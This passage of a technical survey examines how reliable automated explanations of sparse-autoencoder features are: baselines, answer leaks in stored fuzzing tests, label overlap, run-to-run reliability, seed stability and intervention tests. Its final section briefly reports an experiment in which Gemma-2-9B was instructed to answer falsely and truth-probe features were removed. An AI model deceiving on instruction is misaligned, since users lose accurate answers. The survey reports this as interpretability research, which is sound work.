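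No restricted SAE comes close to the fully trained one on both sparse probing and explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Across two SAE designs and three model layers, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons and on sparse probing in 21 of 30. But the probing gaps are small, so a good probing result is weak evidence of how much the SAE has learned.

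The frozen encoder is the most relevant of the three for explanations of when a feature is active. With either kind of frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each feature should be active, and the explainer and scorer use only that activity. The 0.88 that the SAE with the soft-frozen decoder reached on the explanation test is therefore not a score for random features. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had explanations that scored above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90, so learning evidently helped. But a filter that accepted everything above 0.7 would still let through that 30%, whose activity depends on random weights.

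The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it may appear. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its permitted directions lining up with a given true feature is negligible. But a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still reach 0.6 with a useful direction, while two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. This learning may not be the main reason for the baseline's performance, since raising the minimum similarity to the random start from 0.8 to 0.95 only reduced the sparse probing score from 0.659 to 0.637.

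Because the true features of a real model are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred far more often than others. Four SAE designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reproduce activations fairly well even when most of its features are not the ones that generated them, and an explainer would still write a label for each feature. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a rejection of SAEs. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new SAE, with the same data and settings, and reporting the gap on each metric separately.

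### Scores earned without the explanation

If the test items give away the answers, the explanation may contribute nothing to the score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* found such leaks in several public pipelines, most clearly in the fuzzing results stored by Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features and their explanations.

Each stored fuzzing run has about 20 active excerpts and five inactive ones, all with some tokens marked. The code that builds the items marks them in different ways:

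1. In an active excerpt, it marks every token on which the feature reaches at least 30% of its maximum for that excerpt.
2. It then counts all the tokens in the active excerpts on which the feature is active at all, however weakly, and takes the average per excerpt, rounded up.
3. In each inactive excerpt, it marks that number of tokens, chosen by a random-number generator.

Weakly active tokens add to the count in step 2 but receive no mark in step 1, so the inactive excerpts usually have more marks. For GPT-2 small, inactive excerpts had 3.6 marks on average and active excerpts had 1.9. In one run, every inactive excerpt had two marks and every active excerpt had one. Anyone who noticed this could get all 25 answers right without knowing what the feature was.

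The study tested a rule that answers "no" whenever an excerpt has the number of marks set in step 2, and "yes" otherwise. Over 1,001 runs on 500 features, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language models that had read the explanations reached 0.838.

This comparison favours the rule, because the researcher supplies the number of marks in the inactive excerpts. Another version uses only the unlabelled items, and gives "yes" for any excerpt with fewer marks than the excerpt with the most marks in the run. It scored 0.902 on 500 new features, against 0.844 for the language models, using an analysis fixed in advance. The 27 runs on Gemma-2-2B were too few to tell whether this version beats the language models there.

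A simulation can also score well from token position alone, without using the explanation. Neuronpedia's GPT-2 excerpts are 17 tokens long, and the code centres them on the token where the feature is most active, so the peak is the ninth token in 91.3% of the active excerpts. A simulation that predicts activity only on the middle token, for every feature, has an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations. The researcher also trained a small network to predict the activations in these excerpts. It scored 0.526 when given the explanations and 0.438 when trained without them.

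To test whether the scorers used this shortcut, the study rebuilt the fuzzing items so that inactive excerpts had the same patterns of marks as active ones. The count rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance level. The score from Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001, so Llama had apparently not been counting marks. The evidence is less clear for Gemini 2.0 Flash, another original scorer. Gemini was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an active excerpt if the middle token was unmarked, but those excerpts may have been harder to judge.

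A direct way to test whether the explanation matters is to shuffle the explanations among the features. The study combines this control with the shortcut rules. Let S(e) be the score with the real explanation, S(ẽ) the score with a shuffled one, and R the best score of any rule that looks only at how the items were built. A score counts as evidence about the explanation only if

S(e) > R ≥ S(ẽ)

Some scorers clearly use the explanation. The study cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text at random positions, which removed the position cue. On these passages, the average correlation with the real activations for Jev, a commercial scorer, was 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The real explanation did better for 46 of the 49 features. An open model with 8 billion parameters also passed this control, scoring 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled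 ones. These scores are much lower than those on the stored excerpts, partly because the passages are longer.

The study does not show that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. A shortcut that raises all scores equally would not change the ranking. Jev ranked the 49 features fairly similarly on the stored excerpts and on the natural passages, with a rank correlation of 0.732. This is weak reassurance, because it comes from one scorer and one SAE, and the study could not establish how well its test would detect a real change in ranking. The absolute scores are the bigger problem. A fuzzing score of 0.84 looks good compared with 0.5, but a rule that counts marks scores 0.90.

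### Explanations that fit many features

An explanation can outscore its shuffled counterpart without identifying which feature it describes. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* measured how often this might happen, using 722 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier study of circuits. The features had only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features in 18 places across the two models.

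The paper expresses the loss in bits. For N features, where nₐ of them have label a, a label reveals on average

I = log₂ N − Σₐ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ

bits about which feature it belongs to. For example, if four features have the labels "plural nouns", "plural nouns", "he" and "she", picking out one feature takes 2 bits, but the labels supply only 1.5. Picking out one of 722 features takes 9.50 bits, and the hand-written labels supplied 6.65. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features. "The model uses a plural-noun feature here" is therefore much less specific than it sounds.

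Ordinary detection can't reveal how many features a label fits, because the score is the same whether it fits one or a hundred. Shuffling the labels doesn't reliably reveal this either, because a "plural nouns" feature in this corpus would get the same label back about one time in seven.

Features can share a label because it is too broad for each of them. The annotators' notes describe some "plural nouns" features as active in algebra and others in scientific text, and testing the label on plural nouns from other contexts would show that it is incomplete. Features may also share a label because they are active on the same text, perhaps because the model carries the same information through several layers. In that case, the label correctly describes each feature's activity, and no better description of the text would separate them. The paper accepts that some of this redundancy may be harmless.

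Its main proposal is discrimination scoring, which compares a feature f with the other features that are most often active on the same text. For each similar feature g, the tester samples excerpts t⁺ on which only f is active and excerpts t⁻ on which only g is active. The scorer J rates how well each excerpt fits f's explanation, and the score is the proportion of pairs in which

J(t⁺) > J(t⁻)

averaged over the similar features. If "plural nouns" describes both f and g equally well, the result will be about 0.5, however well the label does on ordinary detection. With eight similar features and four pairs for each, the paper estimates the cost at roughly 32 times that of a single detection score.

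Another proposal, which needs no new calls to a language model, is to divide the detection score by the number of features with the same label. This seems too crude to be useful. It would divide the score of every "plural nouns" feature by 101, even if the features were duplicates. It also counts only exact matches, so an explainer could avoid the penalty by wording the same vague description differently each time.

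The 82.1% figure is not an estimate for automated explanations. The corpus has many features from the same area of grammar, and its labels average three words. The paper predicts even more overlap among machine-written explanations but does not measure it. Explainers often write whole sentences, so identical wording could well be rarer even if the meanings are just as similar. The paper also did not test discrimination scoring.

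### What a finding should have to beat

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a general case for such baselines. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the pictures. It had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

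The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. It lists reported cases for probes, SAEs, circuits and other methods, and argues that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternatives, not just against random guessing. Neuroscientists can't build a brain that is normal except for having learned nothing, but researchers can easily make the equivalent neural network. They can randomise all or some of the weights, rotate the activations at random, shuffle the labels, or use a checkpoint from partway through training. Researchers can use each alternative to answer a different question, so the paper recommends reporting which one they used.

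The comparison gives a simple significance test. Suppose the analysis scores T on the real model, and T₁, …, T_B on B randomised versions. Then

p = (1 + the number of randomised scores that are at least T) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random models reaches the real model's score, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applied this test to probes on the language model BERT. At every layer, a probe for the sentiment of film reviews did far better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat the random versions only at the middle layers.

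One could reply that these random networks differ from the salmon. The salmon's signal was noise, and a correction for multiple tests removes it. A random network's activations depend on the real text it receives, so a good score may be correct.

Heap and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and give a simple mathematical reason for it. Let z be a long list of numbers, mostly zeros, that records which words or concepts are present, and suppose the activations are x = Dz for some matrix D. If a random layer multiplies them by a matrix W, the result is

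Wx = (WD)z

The same sparse list z remains, but with different directions, so an SAE can still find it. Real layers also include non-linear steps, but in the team's small-scale experiments, a random network with such steps seemed to preserve the sparse structure or even strengthen it. It is still unclear which of these effects explains the Pythia results. The noise control fits the reply, because its tokens have no consistent representation to preserve and its scores are near chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise notes that much part-of-speech information is already in BERT's embeddings and survives random layers.

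The effect may be weaker where the important concepts do not correspond to particular tokens. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that a concept such as a knight fork need not appear as a sparse pattern in the data the way a rare word does.

The reply is right about the activity claim. "Active on the word 'Stark'" can be a true description of a feature in a random network, and it then deserves a high score. But that score isn't evidence that the model learned the feature in training, or that it computes anything with it. Those conclusions depend on how far the trained model exceeds the random one. In another experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model.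 The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. This fell to about 38% after random layers. The trained layers ended up clearly above the random ones, and only that difference is evidence of what they learned.

### Which baseline rules out which conclusion

Baselines that use random models or restricted SAEs can show that a good average score is uninformative, but not which explanations to reject, because a feature in a trained model has no counterpart in a random one. Shuffled explanations and comparisons with similar features can be applied to one explanation at a time, so they suit a filter better.

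| Baseline | False conclusion that it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Fresh noise in place of each token's embedding | The pipeline gives good scores only when there is something to describe |
| Model with random weights | A good average score means that training produced the features |
| SAE with a frozen encoder | A good score means that the SAE learned when the feature should be active |
| SAE with a frozen decoder | A good score means that the SAE learned the feature's direction |
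| Rule that reads only how the items were built | A score well above 0.5 must come from the explanation |
| Shuffled explanation | The scorer used the content of this explanation |
| Similar features | The explanation identifies this feature and not just a group of features |

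## Do the scores repeat?

An explanation can beat every baseline on one set of excerpts and still do badly on another. Researchers who keep only the explanations that score above a threshold need to know how often this happens, because some high scores will be due to luck. They can find out by running the pipeline several times, changing a choice that shouldn't matter each time, and comparing each feature's scores.

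### Measuring agreement between runs

The usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which medical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements of the same patients agree. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive it from a simple model. For explanation scores, the model gives the score of feature i in run j as

xᵢⱼ = μ + rᵢ + vᵢⱼ

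where μ is the average over all features, rᵢ is the distance of feature i's true score from that average, and vᵢⱼ is a random error that differs from run to run. The ICC is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between features:

ICC = σ²ᵣ / (σ²ᵣ + σ²ᵥ)

With k runs, the estimate is

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W)

where B is k times the variance of the features' average scores, and W is the average variance of each feature's own scores.

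For example, suppose three features are each scored in two runs. The first scores 0.9 and 0.7, the second 0.5 and 0.7, and the third 0.3 and 0.5. Their averages are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which have a variance of 0.04, so B is 0.08. Each pair of scores has a variance of 0.02, so W is 0.02. The ICC is (0.08 − 0.02)/(0.08 + 0.02), or 0.6. By a common convention, an ICC of at least 0.75 is good, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, and anything lower is poor. The estimate is negative if W is larger than B. The true value can't be negative, so Liljequist and colleagues regard a negative ICC as a bad estimate.

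Researchers often pick the ten or twenty best-explained features for further study, so it also matters whether the same features rank highest each time. The Jaccard overlap of two top-k lists is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For two random lists drawn from N features, it is about k/(2N − k). Dividing the observed overlap by this value gives the lift, which is 1 at chance. With 200 features and lists of ten, the lift is 39 if the lists are identical and about 2 if they share one feature.

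### What changed in each experiment

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* applied both measures to SAE features from Pythia-160M and from Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. It used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, which measures whether a feature's strongest activations occur on text that fits the explanation. Google's Gemini Flash was always the scorer. Four experiments each varied one choice:

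| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Source of the texts (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code), and so the explanation and score | Explainer, scorer |
| Draw | Ten texts chosen at random from the feature's top 100, five times, and so the explanation and score | Corpus, explainer, scorer |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini, and so the explanation and score | Ten example texts, scorer |
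| Paraphrase | Wording of the explanation (the original and three rewordings) | Meaning, test texts, scorer |

None of the experiments kept the explanation fixed and changed only the test texts. If a feature's score fell on a new draw, the new explanation may have been worse, or it may have been equally good but tested on harder texts.

These are the ICCs, with Pythia first and Apertus second:

| Experiment | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
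|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation made little difference to its scores, except for fuzzing. Every intraclass correlation (ICC) for a new corpus or a new draw was poor. Across draws, the lists of top ten features by simulation score overlapped no more than random lists would, with a lift (overlap relative to chance) of 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus. For detection, the lift was 2.09 on Pythia, or about one shared feature in ten, and 0.99 on Apertus.

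Some of these figures depend as much on the set-up as on the metrics. Each detection test had only ten active and ten inactive texts, so one changed answer moved the score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation across features in the draw experiment. A test with 100 texts of each kind, like that of Paulo and colleagues, should be less noisy. Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, so there were few real differences between features for the ICC to detect.

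The negative ICCs for simulation and purity are probably also invalid. On Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. Chance alone is unlikely to move an average over so many features that far, so each draw probably changed something that affected all of them. Liljequist and colleagues show that the version of the ICC used for draws is invalid when whole runs shift like this. A rough correction, based on the published averages and standard deviations, raises the Pythia ICCs for both metrics to about 0.12, which is still poor. The lift was also near chance, and such shifts do not affect it because it depends only on rankings.

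### What low reliability does to a threshold

Suppose that an explanation scores 0.90 on detection, where the average is 0.67. Under the model above, its expected score on a new draw is

μ + ICC × (observed score − μ) = 0.67 + 0.178 × (0.90 − 0.67) ≈ 0.71

where 0.178 is the ICC for detection across draws on Pythia. Most of its lead over the average disappears. This is regression to the mean: a feature picked for its high score probably had a lucky error, and there is no reason to expect the same luck next time. The average of 0.67 comes from the corpus experiment. With the average from the draw experiment, about 0.62, the expected score would be 0.67.

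The calculation assumes that errors are independent between draws and equally variable for all features, and that no draw shifts every score together. It also assumes that the expected new score rises linearly with the old one, which holds exactly if the true scores and the errors are normally distributed. Detection scores come in steps of 0.05 and can't exceed 1, so the linear relationship is only an approximation. It is least certain for extreme scores, and 0.90 would have been very extreme in the draw experiment.

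Applying a threshold to these noisy scores leads to wrong decisions. If scores are normally distributed and the threshold is one standard deviation above the average, 16% of features pass on any one draw. With an ICC of 0.178, only about 23% of those would pass again on a new draw. Even with an ICC of 0.75, only about 57% would.

Averaging over several draws helps, because it reduces the error variance. The average of m draws has a reliability of

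m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

so an ICC of 0.178 rises to 0.52 with five draws and to 0.75 with fourteen. In the draw experiment, however, every draw produced its own explanation. Such an average would measure how well the pipeline tends to explain a feature, not how good any one explanation is. To judge a single explanation, the researcher should keep it fixed and average over new test texts.

### Noise or a different kind of text?

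A low ICC across corpora may reflect real differences in how a feature behaves in different kinds of text, rather than a fault in the scores. One Pythia feature in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* was active on bacteria and infections in ordinary text and on computer viruses in code. Its simulation scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.88. Another feature had explanations about products and services on the Pile and C4, but its explanation on Wikipedia was "Disclosures, revelations, or directives", and its simulation score fell from 0.81 to 0.44 there. The feature may have a different role in encyclopedia articles, or ten unusual examples may have misled the explainer.

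Repeated draws from each corpus could separate a real dependence on the kind of text from noise. A real dependence would produce a gap between corpora that persists from draw to draw, whereas noise would produce gaps just as large within one corpus. The corpus experiment had only one run per corpus, so it can't distinguish the two for individual features. Overall, noise seems to account for much of the instability. The Pile and C4 are both general web text, yet their top-ten lists for simulation overlapped less than chance would predict. Draws from a single corpus also gave very unstable scores.

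### Similar wording, unstable scores

Checking that the explainer writes much the same thing each time is no substitute for repeated scoring, because similar explanations can get very different scores. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Changes in the explanation can hardly account for that spread, so the researchers attribute it to the test texts.

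Across all features, explanations from different draws were more alike than those from different explainers, with average cosine similarities of 0.89 and 0.85 on Pythia. Yet the scores were far less stable across draws. The similarity measure is also not very sensitive. Explanations of one Apertus feature mentioned headings, the ends of phrases, the passive voice and assembly language, but still had an average similarity of 0.81.

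### Pipeline choices and SAE architecture

Researchers often use average explanation scores to argue that one SAE design is better than another. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* therefore tested three designs (BatchTopK, Matryoshka and a standard ReLU SAE) and compared how much of the variance in scores came from the design and how much came from the four pipeline choices. Design accounted for 3% or less of the variance in seven of the eight combinations of model and metric. In the eighth, detection on Apertus, design accounted for 15% and the choice of corpus for 46%.

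These shares cover only the variance from the five sources, and they depend on which alternatives the researchers chose. Including source code among the corpora probably increased the corpus share. But another comparison supports the same conclusion. On Apertus, the BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.70 on detection, while the other two designs averaged 0.62. In the explainer experiment, the same BatchTopK SAE averaged only 0.62 with the same explainer and scorer, matching the other two designs' earlier score.

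A stable average doesn't show that individual features' scores are stable, because the average could stay the same even if the features changed rank in every run. *SAEExplainer*, for instance, reports that one of its main scores stayed between 75 and 79 across four random seeds, and concludes that the method is robust. That result supports comparing averages, but not individual features.

### The Stability Check

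*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* proposes a Stability Check to run before drawing conclusions from scores:

1. Choose one factor to vary. Random draws are the default, because they are cheap to repeat and often cause the most instability.
2. Run the whole evaluation several times, changing only that factor.
3. Calculate the ICC for each metric. Below 0.5, the scores are unreliable.
4. Calculate the lift for the top-k features. Below 2, the selection is close to random.

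The five draws on Pythia took six hours and about 6,000 calls to language models. The researchers also ask authors to report the corpus, the method of choosing examples, the number of draws, the explainer's version and at least one measure of stability.

None of the four metrics reaches an ICC of 0.5 across draws on either model, so all of them fail the check in this set-up. The lift threshold is very lenient, since with 200 features, two top-ten lists pass if they share a single feature. The ICC threshold is also low for a filter, because at 0.5 half of the variance is noise. The check applies to a metric as a whole, so researchers can use it to reject a set of scores but not to choose which explanations to keep.

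### Would another SAE have the same features?

Everything so far takes the SAE as given, but SAE training starts from random weights, and a different random seed can lead to different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features of SAEs that differed only in their seed. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, only 30% were shared. For a smaller SAE on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and even with nine seeds, about 35% of features occurred in only one SAE.

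Features that recurred in more SAEs had better explanations on average, but a feature with a high-scoring explanation may not recur. One explanation, about abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, scored 0.865 on detection. That feature had a similarity of only 0.10 to its counterpart in the other SAE, and the counterpart's explanation was about single characters inside longer words.

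Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Removing unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

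Unstable features are more than noise, because as a group they span much the same subspace of the activations in every SAE. Similarly, different pairs of axes can describe positions on the same map without any single axis recurring. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data, in which 80 true features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a shared two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. An explanation of an unstable feature may therefore describe its activity correctly, but the feature depends on the axes that one SAE learned, so researchers should not present it as a natural unit of the model.

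Seed stability also distinguished trained models from random ones. When the same team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable across seeds, although explanations could still get high detection scores.

How many features recur depends heavily on the SAE's design. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the number of features that can be active on each token. In three SAEs on Pythia-70M, 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256. Most features in the last group were rarely or never active, but even among the others only about 16% were stable. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more hopeful, reporting a consistency of 0.80 with suitable design choices. This figure is an average correlation between paired features, not the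 share of features that recur. Both Lim's team and Gerasimov's gave all their SAEs the same data in the same order, which probably made the features easier to match.

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, but Lim and colleagues predicted a feature's stability fairly well from six statistics of a single training run. Their classifier had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 when using only how often the feature is active. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours. To their surprise, features in crowded regions were more likely to recur than isolated ones. A filter could use these predictions to flag features that may be specific to one SAE, but not to approve explanations. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, recurrence alone does not validate a feature's meaning, and an explainer could give the same wrong label to a feature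 in every SAE.

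## How do interventions test whether the model uses a feature as described?

Observational scores, even stable ones, only evaluate claims about when a feature is active. To find out what the feature does, an experimenter has to change its activation and see how the model's output changes.

### The interchange test

The most exacting intervention is the interchange test that Huang and colleagues designed for explanations of neurons. In full, the test of the explanation "years" has five steps:

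1. Find a task that depends on the year and that the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after Y is".
2. Choose a base input, "The year after 2023 is", and a source input, "The year after 2000 is".
3. Run the model on the source input and record the neuron's activation at a chosen token. Call this value z.
4. Run the model on the base input, but set the neuron to z at that token. The model computes everything else as usual.
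5. Read the answer. If the neuron carries the year, it should now be 2001, as it was for the source input.

Write M(s) for the model's run on source input s, M_{a←z}(b) for its run on base input b with neuron a set to z, and τ for the function that reads the answer from a run. The explanation then predicts that

τ(M_{a←z}(b)) = τ(M(s))

for every pair of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the percentage of pairs for which this holds. If 64 of 256 pairs give the source input's answer, the IIA is 25%.

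An IIA means little without a baseline, because some swaps succeed without having any effect. One of the team's tasks was to complete sentences like "Alice didn't come because she". If half the names are women's, a random pair of inputs needs the same pronoun about half the time, so a swap that does nothing would still score about 50%.

The task about years was an illustration. The experiments used two tasks for each of six concepts, including naming the capital of a country and converting miles to kilometres. Huang and colleagues swapped groups of neurons as well as single ones. For each concept, they ranked a layer's neurons by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept, then swapped the top K%, for K from 1 to 100. For comparison, they also swapped random neurons and the neurons whose activation best separated the relevant tokens, such as country names, from the other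 tokens in the test inputs.

### Wrong explanations or wrong units?

On most tasks, the neurons that the explanations picked out did about as well as random ones, so the explanations were little help in deciding which neurons to edit. Neurons explained as numerical did somewhat better than random, but far worse than those chosen by activation correlation. Like the team's precision and recall figures, this result is dated, but it showed that even the most confident explanations could fail a causal test.

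The problem was the explanations, since better neurons were available. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest activation correlation accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The comparison is a little unfair, because the correlation method used the test inputs, whereas GPT-4 was given only excerpts from general text. It also shows that activations observed on text from the task can be a good guide to causal effects.

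But single neurons were also the wrong thing to explain. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has about 6,400 neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping one neuron changed the answer as predicted. In the middle and later layers, effects appeared only when they swapped neurons in several consecutive layers. Even a perfect description of one neuron's activity would probably have failed this test, because hundreds of other neurons contribute to the same function. A failed swap may therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it is correct but the neuron has too little effect on its own to change the answer.

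### Scoring an explanation against steered text

Interchange tests require someone to devise a task with a known answer for each concept. Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring avoids this by measuring whether the explanation describes how steering changes the model's text.

The researchers take 30 prompts per feature and cut each one off at the first token on which the feature is active. The model continues each prompt for up to eight tokens, once normally and once with a fixed amount added to the feature's activation. A scorer model then reads each continuation, followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and the researchers record the probability that it assigns to the explanation as the next words. If x is a prompt, i a steered continuation, g a normal one and z the explanation, the score is

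S = Eₓ[ Eᵢ log p(z | i) − E_g log p(z | g) ]

where E stands for an average. For example, if the scorer gives "Asia" a probability of 1% after the normal text and 4% after the steered text, that prompt contributes log 4, or about 1.39.

A strong enough intervention would get a high score for almost any feature. It would make the model produce the same few words after every prompt, and those words would be easy to describe. Scores are therefore comparable only between interventions of equal strength. Paulo and colleagues define strength as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's normal next-token probabilities p and its steered ones p_I:

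σ = Eₓ[ D_KL( p(· | x) ‖ p_I(· | x) ) ]

This is zero if steering changes nothing, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. For each feature, the researchers search for the amount of steering that brings σ to within 10% of a chosen value.

They also ran two controls, an SAE with 131,072 random directions and the trained SAE with its explanations shuffled among the features. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, real features with their own explanations scored higher than either control. Average scores were higher in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output. Even in those layers, the effects of random features had no simple description.

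In the same layer, features with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. The two scores had little relation in the early layers, where all intervention scores were low, or in layer 41. Paulo and colleagues had expected that some features would be easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. For instance, the feature that promotes words about reputation scores only 0.6 on detection.

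The two scores in this negative relation belong to different explanations. The explainer wrote one from excerpts on which the feature was active, and the other from the tokens that steering made more likely. The relation therefore suggests that a feature's effects may be easy to describe even when its activity is hard to describe, so a low fuzzing score is a reason to try the second kind of explanation before giving up on the feature. The relation doesn't show that good descriptions of a feature's activity are bad descriptions of its effects.

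### Descriptions written from the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed two cheap ways to write such explanations. The first, VocabProj, takes the feature's direction v and applies the step that the model normally uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

Here LayerNorm is a rescaling step and W_U is the model's output matrix. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores in w and the 50 with the lowest. Computing these scores takes a single matrix multiplication, but they leave out anything that later layers do with the feature. The second method, TokenChange, does intervene, by fixing the feature at a high value while the model processes 32 random passages. The explainer then receives the tokens whose scores change most.

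The team compared these descriptions with ordinary ones based on active excerpts, using two tests. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. In the output test, a judge sees three sets of steered text and tries to pick the one produced by steering the described feature, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Each set has 12 continuations, from three openings at four steering strengths, which the team matched by KL divergence.

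Ordinary descriptions usually did better on the input test, while output-based descriptions usually did better on the output test, often by large margins. For SAE features in Gemma-2's residual stream (the running total that each layer reads and adds to), the judge picked correctly for 49% of the ordinary descriptions, 57% of those from VocabProj and 55% of those from TokenChange. TokenChange has an advantage because the test uses the same kind of steering that produced its descriptions. VocabProj lacks this advantage, so its result is more persuasive. Giving the explainer both active excerpts and output tokens produced better descriptions than any single method, with gains of 6–10% on both tests for Gemma-2.

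For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, another group had written several descriptions of each neuron and kept the one with the best simulation score. This selection raised the pass rate on the input test from 85.6% to 89.8%, but the chosen descriptions still did worse than the output-based ones on the output test. Filtering explanations by an observational score won't necessarily select ones that describe a feature's effects well.

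Output-based descriptions also helped the team find text that activates some supposedly "dead" features, for which observational pipelines had found none.

### FADE: four measures of one description

*FADE* scores each description on four measures, three of them observational. An evaluator model writes texts and rates whether the described concept is clearly present, partly present or absent in a text. *FADE* discards texts in which the concept is only partly present.

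| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | The feature's activation on texts written to fit the description and on random texts | \|2 × AUROC − 1\| |
| Responsiveness | Its activation on existing texts with and without the concept | \|2 × AUROC − 1\| |
| Purity | How far the strongest activations are limited to texts with the concept | Average precision |
| Faithfulness | How often the concept appears in the model's output at different settings of the feature | (max R − R₀) / (1 − R₀), or 0 if this is negative |

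Average precision is the average of the precision at each activation threshold, weighted by how much recall increases at that threshold. In the last row, R₀ is the share of continuations that contain the concept when the feature is set to zero, and max R is the largest share at any other setting. If the concept appears in 10% of continuations with the feature at zero and in 40% at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.3/0.9, or 0.33.

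The pattern of scores can show what is wrong with a description. One feature is active on phrases like "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". Its responsiveness and purity are high because the description is close to the real concept, but its clarity is low because the description is too vague for the evaluator to write text that activates the feature. Another feature responds strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, so its clarity and purity are low.

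The researchers used these measures to check descriptions of Llama 3.1 neurons that another project had optimised for simulation. The 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores scored only slightly above average on clarity and responsiveness, and below average on purity.

FADE's faithfulness measure tests only the output claim, so it covers less than its name suggests. It takes the best result from several settings, so random variation alone can raise the score, which the formula doesn't correct for. It also doesn't compare the feature with a random one or hold the strength of the intervention fixed. A filter that used this measure would need to add both controls, as in Paulo and colleagues' method. Boggust and colleagues later used all four of FADE's measures to evaluate descriptions written in a structured language.

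### Information that the model holds but doesn't use

Several studies from 2026 tested whether information that a probe can read from a model's activations affects the model's behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer falsely when asked whether statements were true. They then removed sets of 16 SAE features and measured how often the answer flipped between True and False, and how far each removal shifted a truth probe's output.

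| Features removed | Answers flipped | Shift in probe reading |
|---|---|---|
| Closely aligned with the probe, and the answer is sensitive to them | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Contribute most to the probe's reading, given how active they are | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

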